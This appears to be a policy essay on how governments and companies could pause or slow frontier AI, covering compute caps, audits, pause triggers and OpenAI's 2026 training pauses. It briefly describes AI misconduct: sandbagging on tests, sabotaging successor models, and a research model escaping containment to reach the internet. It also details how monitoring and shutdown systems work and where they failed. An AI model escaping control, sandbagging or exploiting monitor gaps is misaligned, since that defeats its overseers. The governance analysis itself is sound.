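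Under the licence scheme, a machine stops unless its licence is renewed. A regulator could therefore impose a pause within hours, without sending inspectors. But a lost connection or a stolen key could cause a needless stop, and whoever controlled the renewal signal would have great power over every business that depended on AI.

Chips already in use do not have these controls, but the supply of AI compute is growing so fast that those chips could soon provide only a small share of it. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI compute will increase tenfold in two years. At that rate, two years after the controls became standard, chips that have them would supply 90% of all AI compute. For the same reason, every year without the controls adds a large stock of chips that lack them.

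Data centres allow cruder methods, which Barnett and colleagues grade as high. Operators can fit kill switches or limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Slower connections could therefore prevent training while leaving most services for customers running.

The bluntest measure is to stop making AI chips. Rival states could easily verify a moratorium on production, and Barnett and colleagues think it could delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Felipe Calero, 2026) rejects restrictions on chip factories because the collateral damage would be overwhelming. Both may be right. Because the same chips also run harmless AI, a moratorium would hurt many people who had nothing to do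 with the danger, but it would work without anyone having to identify the dangerous uses correctly.

### Four proposals for American companies

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose four ways to slow development inside the United States. They would start with the easiest to carry out and move towards better but harder ones. They stress that none is polished.

The easiest option is to make frontier companies spend all their working compute on outside customers. This amounts to a pause, since they could keep selling their existing models but would have no compute left for training. Capabilities would improve only to the extent that people found more efficient ways to run those models. The group thinks the US government could require this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

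A company could prepare for such a rule by generating training data in advance and storing it. It could also pay another firm to generate data with the company's own models and send the results back, so that work on its next model would be recorded as service to a customer. Lifland and colleagues would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. They suggest that whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce the rule, but would prefer auditors who check that the customers are real.

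A milder rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Much safety research also improves capabilities, and a regulator who knows less than the company would struggle to tell the two apart. The proposed solution is to make the company publish the code and results of its safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But if companies had to publish too much, they might avoid using their real models and methods in safety experiments to keep them secret. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the publication rules worked.

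In Lifland and colleagues' model of the 70/25 split, the published research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Most of the time gained comes at relatively low levels of capability. They consider this a serious weakness, because they expect time to be worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research. They would let the government adjust the shares as it measured each company's progress. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but they think auditors could probably catch this by retraining a model on research tasks to see what it can do.

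The alternative to the split is a rule that companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Modeled progress under this rule is faster than under the split at low levels of capability and slower at high ones, because relying on older models slows research more as AI does more of the work. The rule would also have little effect if recursive self-improvement is slow, so people who doubt that it will happen have less reason to object. And it would delay the point at which a new model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

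Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Exceptions for safety work, testing and monitoring are sensible, but a company could mislabel capabilities research as any of these. Lifland and colleagues would drop the exceptions if they proved too easy to exploit.

Lifland and colleagues prefer a rule that limits risk directly. Several independent assessors, each with the access of an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the average estimate below a ceiling of about 1% a month. In the group's example, the ceiling reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% at full speed to around 40%, while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. The group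 admits that this level of risk is enormously high and points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The ceiling has no fixed effect on speed. A company with good evidence of safety could continue quickly, while one that caught its model trying to corrupt its successor would have to withdraw the model. A company could also stay under the ceiling by using safer methods that need ten times as much compute. But the ceiling depends on assessors' judgement, and nobody can prove that a judgement was biased. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could press for a high one to punish a company it disliked. Compute is a poorer measure of danger, but a limit on it applies to every company equally and makes corruption easier to spot.

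By late November, the argument among supporters of pacing had narrowed to compute limits and deployment delays. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic preferred to keep new models out of internal research rather than move compute to other uses. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rated a compute cap as equal to a delay or slightly better, but considered the difference too small to matter if one was much easier to enact. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect over the long run.

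### What happens to a company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of how a frontier company might divide its compute today. The figures do not come from any one company's records. Out of 100 units, 21 serve customers, and the company trains on the results of 2 of those. Another 4 run the monitors that check for misuse. Capabilities research, including training, uses 64, and research that does little for capabilities uses 4. The last 7 are idle, as spares, new equipment or machines under repair.

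The 70/25 rule leaves only 5 units for everything else, so a company with 7 idle units would break it even if it did no capabilities research. The rule is workable only if it applies to the 93 units in use. The middle column shows how the company would have to change on that basis, counting misuse monitors as part of customer service. The last column shows Larsen and Dean's own example of a gentler limit, which caps the compute that contributes to capabilities at 20%.

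| Use of 100 units | Before | Under the 70/25 rule | Under a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, including misuse monitors | 25 | 65 | 63 |
| Safety and similar research | 4 | 23 | 11 |
| Capabilities research | 64 | 5 | 19 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The 70/25 rule would cut capabilities research by more than 90%, or about sevenfold if published safety research helps capabilities as much as Lifland and colleagues assume. Calero cites an estimate, from one company in one year, that final training runs take about 10% of research compute. That would be roughly 6 of the original 64 units, so under the new allowance the company could not keep up its old pace of final training runs even if it gave up all its experiments.

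By the same estimate, a rule covering only large training runs, as the 2023 open letter proposed, would affect about 6 units. The other 58 would remain available for experiments, data generation and research agents, which produce most new methods. After six months, the company could begin its next large run with better methods.

The rule would cost some companies far more than others. A company with eager customers could sell the extra 40 units, while one with few customers might have to leave chips idle. Leicht recalls Mark Zuckerberg suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to inference, and adds that a cynic might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes deciding which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and, once they pass a threshold, giving companies incentives to move resources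 from them to other uses, such as serving customers.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some independent evidence that less compute means slower progress. It finds that the length of task AI can complete should grow in proportion to compute, so halving compute growth would halve the growth in task length. But its model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which is what supporters of pacing fear most. If AI researchers became good enough at finding better methods with few experiments, cutting compute would slow progress less than the model implies.

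### Whether anyone could check the division

Every number in the table depends on companies keeping honest records of how they use their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company might do this on a website with the same title as their article. The company would log every job's owner, chips, running time and data, then convert usage of different chips to a common unit. People and AI systems would classify each job by whether it improved capabilities. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish a report with the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those classified as not improving capabilities. An independent auditor would check the report.

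Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not stop a company determined to cheat. They worry most about research run on rented or borrowed computers that the logs don't cover, and about capabilities research labelled as something else. Both can happen without anyone lying, as staff learn which descriptions get projects approved. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further safeguards. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the whole capabilities allowance under the 70/25 rule, and a company entitled to 5 units might be using 11. The same error would matter much less under a 20% limit, so the gentler limit would be easier to enforce as well as to accept.

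Delays have the same problem. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. A nine-month rule doesn't mention compute, but it is useless if a new model can do research on unrecorded compute. Compute accounts are therefore worth building first, whichever limit a government later chooses, and they would be useful even if it never chose one.

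### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht sorts the proposals into three types. Input limits reduce what goes into AI development, safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it continues, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. In his view, sustainable pacing means combining the three in sequence.

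The 70/25 split is an input limit, and the risk ceiling works much like a safety gate. The nine-month rule restricts an input, the labour of new models, but it also partly acts as a speed limit because each generation can't help build a successor until nine months later. Leicht also insists that pacing differs from safety legislation. A speed limit could give legislators and cyber-defenders time to react without telling companies how to make their models safe, so someone who dislikes detailed safety rules could still support it.

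Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it, and in November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its remaining error is called its loss, which researchers often express as "perplexity". Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Competitors rarely share such data, so the exchange was a small step towards a common measure.

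Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength, but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable at that stage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. They point out that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z, and would then presumably score badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and useful alongside other measures.

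### Slowing down or stopping

Calero argues that a temporary pause can waste the time it gains. He describes a "critical window", a range of AI capabilities close enough to dangerous levels that researchers can study the danger and use AI to help, but not yet dangerous. In his view, preparation is most effective in this window, so the best policy maximizes useful time there.

Suppose progress would normally take six months to pass through the window. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens delays everything by six months but still leaves only six months inside it. Halving the speed of progress inside the window causes the same delay but leaves twelve months inside it. A six-month pause in the middle of the window would also leave twelve, but only if someone knew when to call it, and Calero doubts that anyone will be sure where the window is, even while passing through it.

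An early pause could even leave people less time in the critical window than no pause would. Chips and methods keep improving while large training runs are paused, and this unused potential, which Calero calls an overhang, allows unusually fast progress once the pause ends. People lose time in the critical window if this catching-up happens then. Staying at one capability level also gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model, and safety researchers may run out of useful things to learn from models at that level.

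Calero would therefore combine several adjustable limits. A cap on each company's research compute would control how fast new methods appear, and a tax would rise steeply as a company neared the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. This second cap would also help protect against fraud, because a giant training run is harder to disguise as serving customers than small experiments are. Companies whose safety plans won approval would get a larger allowance, giving them a commercial reason to do safety research.

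The caps are for harms that might arrive suddenly, such as loss of control. Taxes suit harms that grow gradually, because they let the most valuable work continue. For mass unemployment, Calero suggests a separate tax on AI use that rises with the model's capability, and would introduce it only if the most capable models were replacing workers.

A company could also get around these limits by splitting into several legal entities, each with its own allowance. The limits would also slow the leaders and let followers catch up, which would leave more developers to monitor. Calero accepts that a complete pause would be better if harm came without warning, if preparation were no more useful near the danger than far from it, or if preparation needed more time than any slowdown could provide. People who expect the first sign of trouble to be a catastrophe will think the first condition already holds.

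Much of the dispute over slowing or stopping research disappears if the system can do both. A government that can measure and limit research compute can set the allowance at 50%, 5% or zero, but one that can only switch off data centres can't slow research gradually. However, compute accounts need months of trials, whereas a government could switch off data centres tomorrow.

### How the option wears out

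Limits set as a percentage of a company's compute loosen as that compute grows. If a company's compute grew tenfold in two years, as in the forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite, its 5% allowance would equal about 47 of the original units, not far below the 64 it used before the rule began. The percentage would have to fall every year to keep the limit equally strict.

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can keep running a copy. If the best of them were less than nine months behind the frontier, the nine-month rule would leave regulated companies doing research with weaker assistants than anyone else could download, although few outsiders have enough chips to take full advantage. Open-weight models would also limit Calero's tax, since businesses would switch to a free model if the tax on a commercial one rose too high.

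Copying also helps other developers keep up with the frontier. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and gets some of its ability at much lower cost. Anthropic, in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, wants the US government to disrupt Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Slower progress at the frontier would also leave them less to copy. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from American models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in months matters less than the roughly nine-to-one US advantage in AI compute. On either view, an American slowdown can last only for a limited time unless other countries join it.

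Cheaper training would eventually end even a well-enforced pause. In an older forecast, CNAS, a Washington think tank, expected the cost of training a model of any given ability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, through better chips and better methods. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost $1 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Calero adds that a growing overhang makes cheating more tempting as well as cheaper, because whoever breaks the limit gains a bigger advantage. Limits on research compute should slow improvements in methods, which is a reason to prefer them to limits on training runs alone. But they would not slow improvements in chips, or research in universities and other countries.

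So the later a pause begins, the more it may have to control. Before dangerous models exist, governments could concentrate on training and research at a few companies. Once such models exist but remain secret, governments would also have to guard the stored copies and supervise inference in large data centres. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave home computers alone unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute. In either case, governments would need controls on consumer hardware, one of the measures graded low for readiness.

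## When to start a pause and when to end it

Tools for slowing AI development are of little use without agreement on when to use them, and companies often don't specify this in their own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to "pause development when necessary" without explaining what would make a pause necessary. Fewer people have worked out how a pause should end than when it should start.

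### What could set off a pause

A rule could require a pause once a model passes a test, such as completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single large project to build human-level AI, calls such thresholds "tripwire capabilities". The project would choose them in advance and, if a model reached one, stop until effective safeguards were in place.

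Unlike a pause that starts today, this kind of rule lets safety researchers study stronger models and doesn't require anyone to give up work they are already doing. But a test detects only the dangers its designers thought of, and a developer might train a model to fail it.

The amount of compute used in training is easier to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a key determinant of what a model can do. But better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. Carlsmith cites an estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a compute threshold marking the same level of danger would have to fall by nearly two-thirds every year.

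Incidents tend to persuade people more than test scores do. The Hugging Face breach changed several people's minds within weeks, and laboratory accidents helped bring about a US pause on virus research in 2014. But a pause triggered by an incident comes too late if the first incident is the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A company also has less reason to report a near miss if the report would halt its work.

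A trigger based on the speed of progress would not require anyone to agree on which capabilities are dangerous. It suits recursive self-improvement, where acceleration is the warning sign. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. On another measure, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that was too little to detect a change reliably. A speed trigger might therefore need many months of data, so it would respond late to a sudden acceleration.

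Officials or independent assessors could instead weigh all the evidence and decide for themselves. They could respond to a danger that nobody had written a test for, or dismiss an alarm that had an innocent explanation. They could also hesitate, or give in to companies that wanted to continue.

### False alarms

Suppose a regulator tests frontier models every month, and each round has a 2% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.98^12, or about 78.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 21.5%.

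In the earlier invented example, someone who put the danger at 2% no longer wanted the option once the chance of needless use passed about 19%. If every alarm automatically led to a full pause, a year of monthly tests would push the chance past that limit. That person would then want the option only if repeating the tests also raised the share of real dangers caught from the assumed 60% to at least 66%.

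Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 0.5% a year. But if each test catches 90% of real dangers, only 81% would set off both.

A better solution is to make the first response automatic but short, and to let people decide whether to pause for longer. If each alarm stopped work for two weeks while assessors investigated, false alarms would halt work for an average of about three and a half days a year. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a similar system, in which any member of staff could trigger an initial halt through one named contact, without first having to persuade a chain of managers. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

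The senior people might still refuse to act on a real alarm. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the short halt continue unless officials voted to end it, much as UN sanctions on Iran were set to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Officials would then have to take responsibility for ending the halt.

### Breakout time

Even a correct alarm may come too late if governments respond slowly. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if governments took a year to agree on a pause and carry it out, AI systems could by then complete tasks about ten times as long as they could when the alarm was raised.

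One proposal from September 2026 would base the timing of a pause on breakout time, an idea taken from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal's negotiators wanted Iran to remain at least a year away from having a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team ignoring the pause would need to get from the most capable permitted models to dangerous ones. The proposal defines a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with engineered viruses.

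A higher threshold for starting a pause gives the public more useful AI and safety researchers better models to study, but it leaves inspectors less time to catch anyone who breaks the rules. This problem is worse for AI than for uranium because a strong AI model helps developers build the next one, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enriching the rest. The last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous model may therefore take less time than the fifth before it.

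At METR's doubling rate, a pause would have to limit permitted models to tasks about a tenth as long as those a dangerous model could handle to leave one year of breakout time. Two years would require a hundredth, and three years a thousandth. Limiting chips would lengthen the breakout time by slowing a team's progress. If the team progressed at half METR's rate, a tenfold gap would leave two years.

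The proposal asks for a margin of at least two to three years before full recursive self-improvement. Its author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. But the author also thinks full recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace, which would put the strongest existing models within that margin already. The author's instinct is that governments should have several of those models destroyed.

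Few supporters of a pause option have asked for anything so drastic, and it would not work completely, because nobody can destroy every copy of an open-weight model. The proposal would also let the authorities lower the threshold later, for instance if someone published a much more efficient training method. That makes technical sense, but companies would presumably fight hard against a rule that could take away a model they had already paid for.

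### What developers would have to show before restarting

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

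Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how to carry out a ban, and that doing so would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of shared aims can motivate people to work out the details. But a restart condition depends mostly on its details. The signatories of the July 2026 statement include people who think catastrophe quite likely and people who expect AI to go extremely well, so a consensus looks far off even among those who build the systems. If nobody defines what counts as a consensus, a few dissenters could prolong the ban for decades, or a government could announce a consensus whenever it wanted.

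The demand for public support is easier to defend, because scientists can estimate the size of a risk but have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should bear it.

Carlsmith warns against restart conditions as strict as formal proof or near-total consensus, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. He prefers stage-by-stage approval. A developer would submit a safety case, which is a documented argument that the next step is safe enough, and a neutral body would decide whether to approve it. He thinks these cases should be at least as detailed as those regulators already require for nuclear power and commercial flight. The standard could also change if, for example, developers outside the agreement were catching up, because holding back approved developers would then achieve less.

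The advantage of approval by stages is that each decision concerns a model only slightly stronger than one researchers have already studied. But ten steps that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe add up to a combined chance of almost 10%. An assessor who considers one step at a time may never have to defend that total, so a limit on the combined risk would help.

Approval is also harder to arrange between rival countries than within one. Assessors would need to see a developer's most valuable methods, and Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed to an international body would reach China. Secret projects could then use those methods to catch up sooner, which would reduce how long a pause could safely last.

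### When further delay stops being worthwhile

A government could also end a pause when waiting longer would do more harm than good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out when that would be for people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

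Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, which is a 2.5% risk of death each year. Safe superintelligence would reduce this to about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old, and so raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Safety research meanwhile reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone. Waiting is worthwhile as long as that chance falls by more in a year than the harm done by a year's delay. If m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch, m₁ the risk afterwards and r the rate at which the danger from AI falls, the best time to launch is when that danger has dropped to

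p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The formula does not include the initial level of danger. A higher initial level means a longer wait, but the wait ends at the same point.

Carlsmith accepts this reasoning but thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is much too high. He bases his test of 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year on the two lower figures given earlier, 0.75% for living people and 0.1% for the end of civilisation. The second figure applies to future generations, to whom he gives great weight.

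These figures lead to very different results. Suppose the danger from AI starts at 20% and halves every year, so r is 0.69. The last two rows use Carlsmith's figures in Bostrom's formula and assume, as Carlsmith does, that safe superintelligence would remove the other risk entirely.

| Harm from waiting | Yearly risk | Best length of delay | Danger from AI at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of living people (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
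| Deaths of living people (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 4.2 years | 1.1% |
| Destruction of civilisation by other causes (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 7.1 years | 0.14% |

All three figures support a delay of more than two years, but the delays they imply differ more if safety research is slow. If the danger fell by only 5% a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula would be to launch immediately, at a risk of 20%. With the figure of 0.1%, it would be to wait about 46 years, far longer than Carlsmith thinks a pause is likely to hold. People who agreed on every technical fact could therefore still disagree by decades about when to restart, depending on whether they count only people alive now or also everyone who might live later.

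Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom nonetheless reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

The test is also hard to apply, since nobody can measure how fast the danger is falling. Bostrom considers this problem in a version of his model where the decision depends on safety tests rather than a fixed date. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, and one with a 10% chance fails 10% of the time. If those chances stayed the same, the safer system would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time and the more dangerous one 33%. Five passes would therefore be weak evidence that the danger was 10% rather than 20%, though such tests are better at identifying extremely dangerous systems.

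Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means developing a highly capable system quickly and then pausing. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself, and to remain fast for about a year. The breakout-time proposal calls for stopping years earlier. Bostrom's plan makes sense for a developer that can keep control of its system and is safely ahead of its rivals. If rivals are close behind or could steal the model, stopping earlier is safer, even though researchers would learn less from the weaker models available.

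Postponing a launch can also become a habit. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer beside cold water who intends to jump in but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but is more worried about an international body with wide discretion over timing.

### The US pause on virus research

In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause began immediately and was to last until the government adopted a policy on which experiments to fund. That policy did not yet exist, but the government expected to finish it in less than a year.

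The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted more than three years. An advisory board held public meetings and drafted recommendations, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own framework only on 19 December of that year, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts thought important questions were still open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

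The head of a funding agency could exempt research from the pause if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the pause affected 21 projects, and 10 eventually received exemptions.

For some researchers, the pause lasted well beyond 2017. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the federal office for health emergencies, describes two influenza projects whose researchers had to redirect their money to other work in 2014. The new framework required a separate review of each project, and their funding agency did not release money for the original experiments until 2019. Reviewers approved both with changes. The review was more than a formality, since reviewers later rejected the riskiest parts of two other projects.

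The same thing happened in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy. The White House approved that policy in July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In September 2026, the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects would remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had another 120 days to write detailed instructions. The policy also bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, so some of these suspensions may be permanent.

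Neither pause could end until officials completed a document, and the waiting researchers could do nothing to meet that condition. An AI developer in the same position could not end a pause by making its models safer. A government could avoid this by writing a provisional standard before any pause began and specifying that the standard would apply if officials had not agreed on a better one by a set date.

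The comparison is limited because the 2014 pause affected a small number of publicly funded projects. An AI pause would cost companies billions of dollars, so officials would be under more pressure to finish a standard quickly or to lift the pause without one.

### Progress stored up during a pause

If developers could use the whole overhang that Calero describes on the day a pause ended, AI might advance suddenly. Bostrom thinks this could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. In the worst case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control them.

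The estimates already mentioned give a rough idea of how much potential progress might build up during a pause. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, methods become eight times as efficient in two years. If the supply of AI compute also grows tenfold in that time, developers could put about 80 times as much effective compute into their models after a two-year pause as before it.

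This estimate is probably too high for a pause that also limits research, because finding better methods takes a lot of compute. Carlsmith expects those limits to slow the improvement of methods, though he notes that AI systems doing research could speed it up. A pause that stopped only large training runs would let many more improvements accumulate.

Lifting restrictions in stages could also avoid the sudden advance. Suppose a regulator let developers triple their effective compute at each step, and assessed the results before allowing the next. Four steps would cover the 80-fold increase. If each took three months, progress that could otherwise arrive in a single training run would take a year, and safety researchers would have four new generations of models to study along the way. Every developer would want to skip a step, because the first to do so would gain a large lead. The regulator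 would therefore have to keep monitoring compute for at least a year after the pause officially ended.

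## Pauses that companies can carry out themselves

An AI company can pause its own training without a new law or a rival's consent. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, and those pauses are the best evidence yet of how a pause works in practice.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

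OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, the highest in OpenAI's safety policy. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the pause to late July. If that is right, only the breach can have started it, because the worrying test results for Astra came on 7 August.

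Some work stopped for much longer than two weeks. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. Safety and alignment research jobs moved to more secure systems first. In mid-August, many jobs and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. The company delayed that run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and study how its models behaved, and it gave no start date. Other research and work on customer products continued.

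OpenAI's two-week pause gave it time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses (red-teaming) and extend its monitoring. The company decided for itself when it had done enough. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no figure. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing needed to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost weeks of training probably mattered more to a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure.

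The September pause came after a research model in training gained limited internet access on the 20th. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule requiring staff to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that such an alert was false.

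OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. The public learned of the pause on 25 September. Less capable models were exempt, and OpenAI apparently left its existing products running. It said it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap in its network restrictions was closed and had done more red-teaming. The Japanese news account *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that engineers built blocks into two independent layers. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with better alignment training. It didn't publish the cost of this pause either, but it lost 11 days of frontier training and abandoned a run.

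OpenAI also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the September pause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Kahn thinks the September escape suggests that the improvements made after July were insufficient. They did make OpenAI much better at noticing danger. Hugging Face noticed the problem first in July, but in September OpenAI's own monitors caught it within 15 minutes, though the company was still slow to stop it. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

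### The machinery for stopping

OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the work. The pause therefore happens by default, as the return of UN sanctions on Iran did.

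OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference adds roughly 20% to the compute that inference uses. If half of the compute that Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses for capabilities research went to monitored inference, the monitors would need about 6 of the company's 100 units of compute, roughly as much as its final training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors.

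In November OpenAI described a faster way to carry out a halt. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system called Control Room can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a research job needs permission each time it runs a model. Once Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software that runs the models refuses its next request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

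Control Room works even if researchers forget to build a stop function into their own programs. If it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request. A fault could needlessly halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, but the work could presumably resume once engineers had fixed the fault.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring system triggers the stop. If an alert took 30 minutes to reach staff and they took another 30 to assess it, the model would run for an hour first. OpenAI has removed that wait for one obvious danger, so work now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. Control Room would presumably not stop pretraining, because pretraining does not require permission to generate text, so a pause on all frontier training would need a separate mechanism.

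### What the companies had promised

Governments and companies had discussed conditional pauses for years before OpenAI carried one out. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the promised safeguards were not in place. Anthropic likewise promised in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures fell behind.

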